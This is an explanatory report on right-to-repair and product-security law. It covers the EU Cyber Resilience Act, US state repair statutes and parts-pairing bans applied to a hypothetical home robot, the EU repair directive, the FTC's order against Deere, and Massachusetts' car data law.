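A vendor's own update can be a substantial modification. The Commission's draft guidance describes an app that organises a person's emails and documents. An update makes it analyse their content, build a profile of the user and decide by itself what to show or suppress. The draft treats this as a substantial modification because a tool that the user controlled has become a system that makes decisions. It treats an update the same way if a program that encrypted files on the user's device starts sending them to the vendor's servers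 for encryption, even though the vendor made the change for security reasons. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance also mentions updates that materially alter where data goes.

Amazon's withdrawal of on-device audio processing from the Echo was a similar kind of change. A vendor that did the same to a speaker covered by the Act might have to assess the product again, but it would not have to ask the owner's permission or restore the old setting. The draft also does not require a new assessment for functions that the vendor foresaw and covered in its original risk assessment. A vendor could therefore sell a speaker with an AI assistant switched off, having already assessed its risks, and turn it on later without any further check.

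Ordinary repairs are usually not substantial modifications. In one of the draft's examples, a manufacturer replaces a server's faulty memory with a faster type. The server remains the same product because it still does what the manufacturer assessed. The repair would be a substantial modification if the new memory changed how the server carried out its core functions in a way the manufacturer had not considered.

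Private owners who modify their devices should not become manufacturers under the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, describes whoever carries out a substantial modification as the manufacturer. But under Article 22 of the Act, people outside the supply chain count as manufacturers only if they also make the modified product available on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. An owner who replaces a vacuum's firmware and keeps using it at home is not supplying it commercially, and someone who later sells the vacuum privately probably isn't either.

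Volunteers who write replacement software are also mostly exempt from the Act. Orrick explains that free, open-source software does not count as placed on the market if its developers do not make money from it, and that a donation link alone does not change this. The software would count as placed on the market if the developers charged for it or required people to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility.

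The rules are more likely to apply to a small business that buys discarded vacuums, installs independent firmware and sells them. If the new firmware is a substantial modification, the business takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole machine if the change affects its overall security. Those duties include setting a support period and reporting exploited flaws. This protects buyers, who would otherwise have nobody to fix the new software, but it may also discourage the people best placed to keep abandoned machines in use. The final guidance is less demanding for products from before December 2027. The March draft would have required full compliance after a vendor substantially modified one, but Orrick reports that the final version does not require the entire product to meet the new standard.

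The Act exempts spare parts that are identical to the ones they replace. A different part that handles data, such as a wireless module with a newer chip, counts as a separate product, and its maker must show that it is secure, even if fitting it does not substantially modify the robot. The draft lets the maker take compatibility with an old machine into account, provided that it deals with the resulting risks in other ways. Even so, an independent company that wants to make a few hundred replacement circuit boards for a discontinued vacuum will face costs that the maker of a plastic brush does not.

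## Repair statutes applied to a home robot with a faulty part

Suppose the joint controller in one elbow of a two-armed home robot fails, a fault that security updates cannot fix. The controller is a small circuit board that drives the joint's motor and measures its angle. The owner buys a working one from someone who is scrapping the same model and fits it, but the robot's software does not recognise the board's identification number and keeps the arm switched off.

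This is parts pairing. Right-to-repair laws in a few US states would help this owner, but an EU directive that took effect in summer 2026 would help the owner of a broken washing machine more than the owner of this robot. Because dates matter a good deal in these laws, this example assumes that the vendor first made and sold the model in February 2026 and that the controller fails in December.

### What vendors must supply in four US states

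Oregon and Colorado passed electronics repair laws in 2024, *SB 1596* and *House Bill 24-1121* respectively. Washington followed in 2025 with *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483*, as did Texas with *H.B. No. 2963*.

All four statutes require a manufacturer to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, tools and documents on fair terms. In Oregon, manuals and software tools are free, and an owner can buy parts at the best price the vendor offers its authorised repairers. Documents include circuit diagrams and passwords. The robot's owner needs software that pairs a new part with the machine or calibrates it, and Oregon, Washington and Texas count such software as a "tool".

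| | Oregon | Washington | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Models covered | First sold since July 2015 (phones since July 2021), after a year on the market | First sold since July 2021, after 180 days on the market | First sold since July 2021 | First offered in Texas since September 2026. Vendors have a year from the first sale to comply. |
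| Parts pairing | Banned for models first sold after 1 January 2025 | Banned for models first sold after 1 January 2026 | Banned for models first sold after 1 January 2026 | Allowed |
| Trade secrets | Vendor need disclose only what repair requires | Same as Oregon | Vendor may keep secrets, but cannot withhold a necessary part, tool or manual by calling it one | Same as Oregon |
| Who enforces | Attorney general, after a consumer complaint, for violations from 1 July 2027 | Attorney general only | Attorney general, and possibly private claimants | Attorney general only, after giving the vendor 30 days to comply |

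In December 2026, the owner of the February robot could demand a controller and the pairing software in Washington or Colorado. An owner in Oregon would have to wait until February 2027, when the model would have been on sale for a year. An owner in Texas could demand nothing, then or later, because the vendor first offered the model there before the law took effect.

Makers of home robots are often young companies that do all their own repairs. In Oregon and Washington, a vendor with no outside repair network counts as its own authorised repairer, so it must supply owners with what its own technicians use. Washington also limits the price in that case to the vendor's actual cost of preparing and delivering the part, excluding research costs. Texas, by contrast, exempts parts, tools and documents that the vendor uses only in-house, so a Texan whose robot comes from a company without authorised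 repairers could have no right to any of them under the state's law.

### How the ban on parts pairing works

Oregon, Washington and Colorado ban the same three uses of parts pairing, in nearly the same words. A vendor may not use pairing to stop an otherwise functional part from working, even one the vendor has not approved. It also may not use pairing to reduce the machine's performance or to display misleading warnings about unidentified parts. In Washington and Colorado, the February robot's software would break the first rule by rejecting a working controller because of its number. From February 2027, it would break Oregon's rule too.

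The bans do not cover a similar robot that first went on sale in 2023. Its owner would have to rely on the duty to supply tools and ask the vendor for the software that pairs the new board. Colorado's law is of limited help here because it requires makers of powered wheelchairs and farm machines to provide whatever an owner needs to reset an electronic security lock after a repair, but exempts other digital equipment from that duty.

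Vendors have a reasonable safety objection to unrestricted replacement. If a second-hand controller misreads the elbow's angle by a few degrees, the arm could hit somebody or drop a hot pan. None of the three bans has a general exception for safety, but they protect only a part that is "otherwise functional", which leaves room for a sensible test. A robot could move the new joint slowly, compare the controller's readings with its camera images, and keep the arm below full speed until someone has calibrated it. This would judge the part by how it behaves, whereas a serial number check would reject a perfect unauthorised controller and accept a faulty authorised one.

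The statutes also contain narrower exceptions. Oregon lets a vendor use pairing to limit a battery after a "thermal event", meaning it has overheated. Colorado allows pairing that records and displays a machine's repairs, so a later buyer of the robot could learn that someone had replaced the elbow. Colorado and Washington allow pairing for separate biometric parts, such as a fingerprint reader, because a fake one could let an intruder in.

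Legislators have mostly put the risk of a botched repair on whoever did the work. Oregon's law, for instance, does not make a vendor liable for injuries that an owner or independent repairer causes during a repair, although the vendor is still liable for defects in design or manufacture. Oregon also requires independent repairers, but not owners, to hold a recognised technical certificate.

### Exemptions that could exclude a home robot

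All four laws exclude medical devices, game consoles and, to varying degrees, cars. An ordinary home robot is none of these, though one sold for lifting patients might count as a medical device. Oregon and Washington also exempt garden equipment, so the owner of a Hookii robot lawnmower could not use either law to get its service software. Colorado's exemptions for digital equipment do not include garden machines.

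The Oregon act exempts certain engines and "another power source, including an electric battery", along with equipment that they power. Read literally, this clause would exempt every battery-powered robot, phone and laptop. The legislature cannot have meant this, because the same act sets a start date for phones and makes a special rule about overheating batteries. The clause appears among provisions on off-road engines and vehicles, and a court would probably limit it to them. Until a court rules, though, the answer is uncertain, and a vendor could use the literal reading to resist a request.

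Texas's repair law exempts large home appliances such as fridges and ovens but covers "stand-alone small appliances". A robot vacuum should therefore qualify if its wholesale price is at least $50. A humanoid robot doesn't resemble any of the exempt appliances, so it probably qualifies too.

Vendors can also avoid their obligations under these laws by replacing the product or refunding its price. Washington's law does not apply if the vendor gives the owner an equivalent or better product for free, even if the owner doesn't agree to the exchange. In Texas, the vendor may refund the purchase price to the original buyer instead of supplying anything. Most households would be happy with either, but the result is less good for safety. A vendor that suspects a dangerous fault could replace the machines of the few owners who ask questions and keep its diagnostic tools to itself.

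### Remote authorisation in Texas

Texas also lets vendors require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part or tool will work. The Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), written for American repair shops, warns about this provision. A robot owner in Texas might buy the right controller at a fair price and fit it correctly, but be unable to use it until the vendor's server approves it.

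Requiring remote approval for a replacement controller makes the repair a software tether, because it depends on the vendor's server. If the vendor closes, as Moxie's maker Embodied did, spare controllers become useless even to people who have already bought them. An owner who has disconnected a robot for privacy, as Harishankar Narayanan did with his vacuum, would have to reconnect it to get it repaired. Remote approval could block a controller from a faulty batch or a stolen robot, but a warning to the owner would deal with the faulty batch almost as well and would still work if the server failed.

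Two further exceptions give vendors in Texas more room to refuse. They need not supply anything that would disable or reset an electronic security lock, whoever set it. Oregon and Washington protect only anti-theft and privacy measures set by the owner, and only against people the owner has not authorised. Vendors in Texas may also refuse where a repair could threaten someone's life or health, if they provide physical evidence of the threat. A robot strong enough to lift a child could easily fall under that exception, though the evidence requirement should at least stop vendors from citing safety routinely.

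### How many states have these laws

Published counts of states with right-to-repair laws differ. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (August 2026) listed eight. *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (July 2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, counted 13 and cited the statute for each.

The longer list is the better one, but only nine of its states have laws on consumer electronics: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Texas and Washington. The laws in Maine and Massachusetts cover cars, and those in Maryland and Nevada cover wheelchairs and similar devices. Techdirt included Massachusetts and missed five others. Kansas's law takes effect in July 2027, so eight of the nine were in force in December 2026. Not all of them would help with a robot. Connecticut's covers televisions, radios, game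 consoles and major appliances, and New York's excludes home appliances with digital parts.

Oregon, Washington and Colorado ban parts pairing. Faegre Drinker's survey lists only the first two bans, but Colorado's is in subsection 7 of its section on manufacturers' duties. The survey describes no such ban in the other six electronics laws, and the Texas act has none.

### Germany and the EU repair directive

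A German owner can turn first to the seller, who must put defects right free of charge for two years after delivery, as the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg (2026) explains. A controller that fails within ten months should qualify. Under rules in force since 31 July 2026, a buyer who chooses repair over replacement gets a third year of cover. Both protections apply to goods in general, including robots. The four American statutes offer less because they give owners access to parts but do not make anyone else pay for them.

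Once that cover runs out, the owner has to turn to the manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council's repair directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024), requires manufacturers to repair certain products within a reasonable time and for a reasonable price, even when the shop is no longer responsible. According to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*, manufacturers that provide spare parts for these products must also charge reasonable prices for the parts.

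The directive also bans contract terms and "hardware or software techniques" that impede repair. Rejecting the robot's second-hand controller would be a clear example if the ban covered robots. But a broad exception lets manufacturers use such techniques if "legitimate and objective factors" justify them. Recital 18 in the European Parliament and Council's *Common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024) lists protecting intellectual property as one such factor, and vendors of connected products will surely cite cybersecurity as another. The American bans name the few kinds of pairing they allow, whereas a European repairer may have to dispute a vendor's reasons case by case.

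Under Article 1 of the directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)155* (2024), the repair duty and the ban apply only to products listed in Annex II, and only to the extent that other EU laws already set repair requirements for them. The original list covers washing machines, dishwashers, fridges, electronic displays, welding equipment, vacuum cleaners, servers, phones and tablets, tumble dryers, and goods with batteries for light transport, such as electric bicycles. The Commission added domestic space heaters from 31 July 2026.

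Humanoid robots are not on the list. Robot vacuums aren't covered either, because the entry for vacuum cleaners relies on a 2013 ecodesign regulation that excludes robot and battery-operated models. The owner of a broken Romo therefore cannot require DJI to repair it, although they can require their phone's manufacturer to repair the phone that runs the vacuum's app. The Commission can extend the list as it adopts repair rules for new kinds of product, and home robots would be a sensible addition.

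Two parts of the reform may still help robot owners. Under Germany's new law, consumers can expect a product to be repairable, so an owner could tell the shop that a robot which rejects working parts is defective. But that expectation depends on what is normal for similar goods, and home humanoids are too new to have a norm. Under the directive's recitals, a trader's false claim that independent repair of any goods creates safety risks could also be an unfair commercial practice.

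Member states had to pass national laws and apply them from 31 July 2026. The Commission's page on the directive does not give the number of countries that did so. Germany's Bundestag passed its law on 25 June, as recorded in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1799* (2026), and the upper house let it through on 10 July, leaving only promulgation. In a country that is late, a consumer generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

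### What repair rights add to inspection and disabling

An owner can use the vendor's diagnostic software to learn why a part stopped, as well as which part to replace. Oregon and Washington include "reporting output" and descriptions of service codes among the documents a vendor must provide. With those, the robot's owner might see whether the elbow stopped because its controller burnt out or because the software ordered it to stop. Narayanan had to take his vacuum apart to find out why it had stopped.

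The right covers only the tools that the vendor's own repairers have, and those may be poor, as they seem to have been at Narayanan's service centre. Colorado and Texas also let a vendor withhold tools and documents that it uses only for free remote diagnosis. More vendors may start offering such diagnosis, since a connected robot can report its own faults.

Repair tools reveal even less about the AI. A diagnostic program can show that the camera works and that the arm reaches where the software sends it, but not why the robot mistook a sleeping cat for a cushion. None of the four laws requires a vendor to explain how a model makes decisions or what data it was trained on, and Colorado and Texas expressly exclude source code. Colorado does require vendors to provide embedded software and firmware. If the robot's model runs on a chip in its body, that might include a copy of the model, which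 the owner could reinstall and a specialist could perhaps test.

Repair law helps owners least when they want to disable a feature. Washington defines repair as restoring a product to "fully working order" and lets vendors refuse parts, tools and documents for modifications. Texas has a similar rule. Someone who wants to turn off a robot's face recognition while keeping the rest is asking for a modification, because the robot already works as the vendor intended. The vendor doesn't have to help, although neither state's act forbids the owner to try. Federal copyright law may forbid it if the owner has to break a digital lock.

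The manuals can still help such an owner. A wiring diagram shows which cable feeds the microphone and whether the stop button cuts power to the motors or only signals the computer to stop them, which is useful to know before an accident. Many industrial machines have a service mode in which a technician moves each joint by direct command. If a home robot has one for its repairers, the owner could ask for access too. This mode would be a clumsy way to run the robot without its AI, but the owner might be able to use it to free a trapped hand.

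The bans on parts pairing help only slightly here. They cover replacement parts, so a vendor could probably still sell a robot that will not start if someone unplugs its microphone.

### The repair movement's 2027 model bill

The Repair Association, an American group that campaigns for right-to-repair laws, publishes a model bill for state legislators to adapt. Its *Right to Repair Legislation* describes the 2027 version, updated on 1 August 2026. The bill keeps a ban on parts pairing and, for devices with digital locks, requires tools that can work offline. A vendor could not do what Texas permits, so an owner who had obtained the tools in time could repair a robot that was disconnected or whose maker had closed.

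It would close several other gaps as well:

- Vendors would have to keep repair materials available for ten years after they last made the product. The Oregon act doesn't require a vendor to supply parts it no longer makes.
- A vendor could offer a replacement product instead of repair materials only once, and only with the owner's written consent.
- Each state could choose between enforcement by its attorney general and a right for private parties to sue.
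- The bill no longer excludes cars, medical equipment or garden and farm machines, so a robot lawnmower would qualify.

The template also protects security features that the owner controls. In a robot with cameras, that would distinguish a passcode the owner has set, which a stranger with a repair tool should not be able to remove, from a lock the vendor has installed against the owner. This distinction is a good one, but it is in tension with another provision, which would bar vendors from demanding a serial number or proof of ownership before supplying materials. That provision spares owners an obstacle and respects their privacy, but it also makes it easier for a thief to get the tools for a stolen robot. The owner's passcode would then be the main protection for whatever the robot had recorded.

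The association does not mention a right to switch off an AI function or to learn how one works. Its bill, like the laws the association hopes to improve, is about restoring machines to working order, and it has no legal force until a legislature adopts it.

### Enforcement and the Acme Revival suits

Until a state or a court enforces state repair laws, vendors can ignore requests at little risk. Techdirt wrote on 28 August 2026 that it had not yet seen a state enforce its new repair laws, some of which were four or five years old. The tractor maker Deere settled with the Federal Trade Commission in July, but that case was brought under federal competition law, not a state repair law.

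The statutes themselves cause some of the delay. Oregon's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 a day in penalties, but only for violations from July 2027 onwards, two and a half years after the duties began. In Texas, vendors can avoid a lawsuit by complying within 30 days of a warning and promising not to repeat the violation. In both states, the owner has to persuade a public official to act. The Repair Association's *You have the Right to Repair* advises owners to check when their model was released, ask the manufacturer for what they need, keep a record of its answers, and complain to the attorney general if it refuses. Oregon's attorney general cannot sue without such a complaint.

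Acme Revival, a company that connects owners with repair technicians online, filed the first known suits under Colorado's electronics law. According to Waste Dive, it sued three manufacturers in separate cases in summer 2026: Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants; Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras; and Blackmagic Design, which makes digital camera equipment. Acme alleges that it received hundreds of requests to repair Toast devices and that Toast did not answer its repeated written requests for manuals, parts, tools and firmware. It makes similar claims against the other two. Toast declined to comment, and the others did not respond to Waste Dive.

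The cases could settle whether anyone other than the state can enforce the Colorado act, which matters to robot owners even though none of these products is a home robot. The official summary of the law, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment* (2024), describes breaches of the state's repair statutes as deceptive trade practices. The attorney general can act against those, and Faegre Drinker reads Colorado law as allowing private claims for damages too. If the courts agree, Colorado will be the only one of the four states where an owner or repair shop can sue without waiting for an official. No court had ruled when Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported the suits on 3 September, weeks after they were filed.

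Fraud allegations make Acme an awkward advocate for repair rights. In June 2025 Colorado's attorney general asked a federal bankruptcy court to deny debt relief to the company and its owner, alleging that it had defrauded dozens of customers. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser sues to protect consumers* (2025), Acme charged $25 a day to store devices, rarely disclosed the fee properly, and sued customers who did not pay, and some customers never got their devices back. The allegations have no bearing on whether Toast withheld its manuals, but they matter to anyone handing over a robot that holds a map of their home. Oregon and Washington require repairers to tell customers how they protect privacy. Colorado's act requires independent repairers to disclose only that the manufacturer has not authorised them and whether they use other suppliers' parts.

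## John Deere tractors and Massachusetts cars: who may read and reset the software

Software has kept American farmers from finishing their own repairs. Their dispute with Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, has produced an unusually detailed list of what a vendor must let owners do with a machine's software. That list binds only Deere, whereas state repair statutes apply to whole classes of product. Massachusetts voters approved a more open system for cars in 2020, which carmakers argued would let strangers take control of vehicles.

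### How Deere's software lock worked

A large Deere tractor or combine harvester can contain more than 20 electronic control units, or controllers, small computers that each run part of the machine. When a controller detects a problem, it records a fault code. Some faults also stop or slow the machine. For example, if the system that cleans a diesel engine's exhaust reports a fault, the software can cut the engine's power until somebody resets it, which farmers call limp mode.

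The reset often required a program called Full-Function Service ADVISOR. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states, Deere developed the program around 1999 and supplied it only to authorised dealers. A dealer's technician connected it to the machine, read the fault codes, ran tests and cleared the codes. New controllers, and some new sensors and valves, also needed a software file, which the technician had to download from Deere's server and install. A farmer could fit the right part and still have a tractor that did not work, as with the home robot and its rejected elbow controller.

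From 2017 Deere sold farmers a weaker program that gave less diagnostic information and could not install software on a controller. It later cost $3,160 for the first year. A Deere employee wrote that the price would put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

Farmers often could not tell beforehand whether they would need a dealer. Across 14 families of equipment, the complaint identifies 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve, of which just 185 came with a message to contact one. A farmer might therefore lose a day of harvest to a repair before learning that the last step needed a dealer's technician, at $130 to $200 an hour.

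### The monopoly case and the class settlement

The FTC sued Deere in January 2025. It argued that Deere dominated American sales of large tractors and combines, selling more than its two largest rivals together. Only Deere had the information to build a program that could handle every repair, so it controlled the whole market for such programs. Deere supplied the program only to its dealers, which gave them every repair that required it. The dealers could then charge more, and Deere earned more from parts because its dealers nearly always used Deere's own. One executive explained that when a machine comes into the shop, "we can control the parts going on the machine".

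Deere replied that every manufacturer has a monopoly on its own brand, and that a farmer who dislikes Deere's repair costs can buy a different tractor. The FTC answered that switching brands costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and that farmers cannot compare repair costs when they buy, because nobody can predict what will break over a combine's average life of 17 years. In June 2025 the judge refused to end the case early, but the parties settled before trial, so no court decided who was right.

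The FTC's argument would be harder to make about most home devices. A robot vacuum is cheap to replace, and a young company selling a few thousand humanoids does not dominate a market. Owners of those machines have much better prospects under a repair statute than under competition law.

Farmers had also sued Deere themselves, and that case led to a $99 million settlement in April 2026, according to RFD-TV's *Deere & Co. Reaches $99 Million "Right to Repair" Settlement*. It covers people who paid an authorised dealer to work on certain large machines between January 2018 and May 2026. The settlement was still a proposal in September. Farm Action, a farmers' advocacy group, argues in its guide *John Deere Settlement* (2026) that it falls far short of covering farmers' losses. Lawyers may take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. If they took the full amounts, at most $48 million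 would be left for an estimated 200,000 or more farmers, or about $240 each if everyone claimed.

The payments depend on hours of dealer labour, not on what farmers paid for parts. Farmers must file by 31 December 2026, and those who do nothing will get no money but still give up their legal claims against Deere. WMPL's *Deere settlement is a win for the Right to Repair* (2026) treats the $99 million as part of the FTC's settlement, but the two are separate. Under the FTC's deal, farmers get nothing and Deere pays only $1 million, which goes to the five states for their costs.

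### The ten-year order

Deere and the FTC filed their agreement on 8 July 2026 as a proposed order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). Deere admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC notes that such orders have the force of law only after a judge signs them, but Deere promised to comply in the meantime. The order lasts ten years from the day the court enters it.

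Its main rule is equality with dealers. Deere must offer owners and independent repairers repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms. The price has to take account of what dealers pay and what owners can afford. An appendix lists 27 functions that Deere must provide, including the ability to:

- read and clear fault codes, and test whether a repair has worked
- replace controllers and install Deere's software on them
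- disable or reset an electronic lock or immobiliser so that someone can do a repair
- restart a machine after an emissions shutdown, in connection with a repair
- calibrate the machine's settings to factory specifications
- diagnose faults and reinstall software offline, by 31 December 2026

The offline function spares Deere's customers the remote approval that Texas lets vendors require.

Deere must share any future repair tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. The FTC's chairman argues in the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) that by then a tool is past the experimental stage and likely to affect competition. That is a fair reason to let Deere test unfinished software with a few dealers. But Deere had 1,557 dealer locations in the United States and Canada in 2023, so several hundred could have a tool before farmers did, and Deere could keep it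 just below the threshold indefinitely. The automatic reports to regulators use the same threshold, so the FTC and the states would have to ask about a tool that never crossed it.

The order has other exceptions. Owners cannot clear codes or install software on controllers from one unnamed company, which supplies engines for some Deere machines, until that company agrees. Deere must make its best reasonable efforts to persuade the company. Deere can also withhold its dealers' sales and record-keeping systems, and it need not do anything that conflicts with a law, regulation or official guidance. That last exception could have been large, since a Deere employee had described the Clean Air Act as the company's strategy against repair laws. According to the complaint, however, guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is that owners and independent shops should have whatever emissions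 repair tools dealers have.

Deere must report every 60 days until it has released all the promised functions, then every year, and the FTC can inspect its records with five days' notice. Willie Cade, a board member of the Repair Association, told WMPL that the loopholes were still big enough for Deere to "drive a tractor through". He doubts that the appendix lists everything dealers can do and wants an independent expert to check the software. This would help because farmers can hardly complain about a missing function they don't know exists.

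Ferguson had opposed the lawsuit as a commissioner in January 2025, in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). He now says his objections were procedural and that suing interrupted settlement talks that could have helped farmers sooner. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, complained in her *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2025) that he had voted on political grounds and wanted to delay the relief farmers were owed.

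Ferguson argues that settling gets farmers the tools by the end of 2026, without years of costly litigation. Claire Kelloway, a researcher at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, pointed out to WMPL that a win in court would have set a stronger precedent. Settling is probably better for someone with a broken tractor, but owners of other companies' machines lost the chance of a ruling that might have helped them.

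### What changes for a machine that can stop itself

Before the order, a farmer whose tractor lost power in the field because an exhaust sensor had failed might have had to wait for a dealer. Under the order, the farmer can read the code, fit a new sensor, install any software it needs, clear the code and return the engine to full power. *New John Deere Tools Give Farmers More Repair Control* (Martin, 2026) reports that Deere's tool for owners, PRO Service, gained temporary emissions overrides in summer 2026, which let farmers keep working while a repair is under way.

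The farmer can also find out why the machine stopped, because the order covers live and stored readings from the machine as well as fault codes.

The farmer's options are less clear if Deere or a dealer stops the tractor on purpose, which they have the means to do. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken Deere machines from a Ukrainian dealer to Chechnya and found that somebody had locked them remotely. Nothing in the order forbids Deere to lock a customer's machine. The owner has a right to reset a lock only "to permit equipment diagnosis, maintenance, or repair", so a farmer with a working tractor and an unpaid bill might not qualify.

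The order does not mention source code, and its rule of equality with dealers does not give farmers access to it, because dealers do not have it either. According to the complaint, the dealers' program installs Deere's files but does not let a technician read or change the code inside. The order therefore lets farmers reinstall Deere's software, but not alter it or write their own.

The order does not mention autonomy either, although Deere makes tractors that can work a field with nobody in the cab. It covers every present and future Deere farm machine that depends on digital electronics, so the owner of a driverless tractor should be able to diagnose a failed camera and reinstall the software. But the owner would have no right to learn why the tractor mistook a person for a fence post. The owner would also have no right to change how close the tractor may come to someone before it stops,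 because calibration has to follow factory specifications. Deere also opposes such changes. According to a statement on the website of Horizon Ag & Turf, a dealer, altering a machine can endanger the person who does it, other operators and future owners.

### Massachusetts and remote access to cars

Under the order, Deere still controls who can log in to its repair software. Massachusetts tried to take that kind of control away from carmakers. In November 2020 about three-quarters of its voters approved the Data Access Law, which covers telematics, the systems that connect a car to its maker over the mobile network. The law requires cars with telematics to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" from model year 2022, according to Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025).

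Under the Massachusetts law, owners would see their car's mechanical data in a phone app and could share it with a repair shop of their choice, as the law firm Nelson Mullins explains. Any authorisation for access to the car's diagnostic system would have to come from a common system run by an independent body, not from the manufacturer. The law also lets a repairer send commands to the car's components when a repair requires it.

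The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, sued in December 2020. It argued that no such platform existed, so its members could comply only by removing security controls expected under federal safety law. The state agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. In March 2023 a new attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced that she would start enforcing it on 1 June. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Defendant’s Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff’s Emergency Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2023) defended that decision against the Alliance's last-minute attempt to block it.

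Two weeks after enforcement began, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sided with the carmakers, writing to 22 of them that federal law overrode the state law. It warned that if outsiders could send commands to a car from anywhere, an attacker could interfere with the steering, acceleration or brakes of many cars at once.

In August 2023 NHTSA accepted a compromise that let carmakers comply by giving repair shops short-range wireless access to the car, for instance over Bluetooth, without any long-range connection. This deals with the worst part of the danger, because a thief with a stolen key would have to be near each car, which was not true of the Shark vacuums. However, independent shops could not diagnose cars remotely, as the manufacturer can.

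In February 2025 a federal judge, Denise Casper, dismissed the carmakers' case. She found that the Alliance had no standing to sue and had not proved that the state law obstructed federal law, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). WBUR (2025) quoted the Alliance's warning that the decision would "introduce potential security risks". CollisionWeek's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation Appeals Federal Judge’s Dismissal* (2025) reports that the Alliance appealed on 14 March.

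The First Circuit heard the appeal on 3 February 2026. Much of the hearing concerned another way to comply, which is to switch off telematics in cars sold in Massachusetts, as Subaru and Kia had already done. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) reports that one judge was "troubled" by the idea, and others noted that NHTSA considers telematics important to safety. A connected car can call for help after a crash. The law was meant to give drivers more control over their cars, but some ended up with fewer safety features without being asked.

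The judges urged the two sides to seek a technical solution through mediation. Campbell's office declined three weeks later, saying that it could not rewrite the statute and that talks would only cause delay. The court had still not ruled by 24 August, when Bigelow and Wilson (2026) reviewed the case in *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*, and does not appear to have ruled since.

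Other legislators have become more cautious. Maine's voters passed a similar law in 2023. In April 2026 the state created a commission to oversee it and gave carmakers until September 2027 to provide the platform. The Alliance is challenging that law too. In Congress, a House committee removed wireless data from a national car repair bill in May 2026. The remaining bill would mostly turn the industry's existing voluntary agreements into law.

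NHTSA's warning describes a real danger, but remote access is already dangerous when only the manufacturer has it. In 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found that they could unlock and start many Kia cars knowing only the licence plate. Curry and another researcher then got into a Subaru staff website that let them do much the same to Subarus. Both companies fixed the flaws. These cases weaken the claim that keeping independent repairers out keeps cars safe, but giving those repairers remote access would still add risk, because thieves could steal a login from any shop that had one.

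### Reading, resetting and changing safety limits

The risk of giving someone access to a machine depends a good deal on whether they can read its data, reset it, or change the limits that make it stop. People on both sides of the debate tend to argue as if these were a single power.

Read-only access is the least dangerous kind. A person who can only read a car's data may learn where the driver goes, which is a serious matter for someone with a violent former partner, but cannot make the car move. Many diagnostic connections also accept commands, so a designer has to separate the two functions to make access read-only.

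Resetting a machine can restart it, so a remote reset is riskier than one done by a farmer standing next to the combine, who can see whether somebody is clearing a blockage inside. A reset leaves the safety check in place, so the code will normally come back if the sensor still detects a fault. A careless person, whether owner or dealer, could still keep clearing a brake warning and carry on driving.

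The best-known official review of manufacturers' safety claims is *Nixing the Fix*, which the FTC sent to Congress in May 2021. It focused particularly on phones and cars and, as Khan recalls, found "scant evidence" to support manufacturers' justifications for restricting repair. On privacy, for example, the FTC had no data suggesting that independent shops misuse customers' information more than authorised ones do. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that independent repair is safe, and nobody systematically counts injuries from bad repairs. Still, manufacturers had every reason to produce evidence for their claims if they had it, and their failure to do so counts against them.

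The FTC went further in its complaint against Deere and called the company's safety and environmental objections a pretext. It noted that Deere enables this kind of repair in other parts of the world, and it quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet" against repair laws. The FTC chose that quotation to support its case, and Deere never had to answer it at trial.

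Changing a safety limit is different, because there is good evidence that some owners will do it. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car but requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel, and it gives a warning if it detects no pull from a hand. In 2018 a company was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clipped to the steering wheel and imitated that pull, and NHTSA ordered the company to stop selling it. A similar trick still worked in 2021, when Consumer Reports used a weighted chain to help make a Tesla drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat.

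The EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, often with products that rewrite the engine's software. Deere's worry about emissions therefore has some basis, whatever its employees wrote about lobbying. Other people breathe the exhaust and share the road with the inattentive driver, so the usual defence of owners' freedom, that they risk only their own property, does not apply.

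Better software locks might have protected some of the trucks' emissions controls, but they would not have stopped the Autopilot Buddy, a weight on the steering wheel that needed no access to the car's software. A camera that watches the driver's eyes would counter such a device better than a law against reading fault codes.

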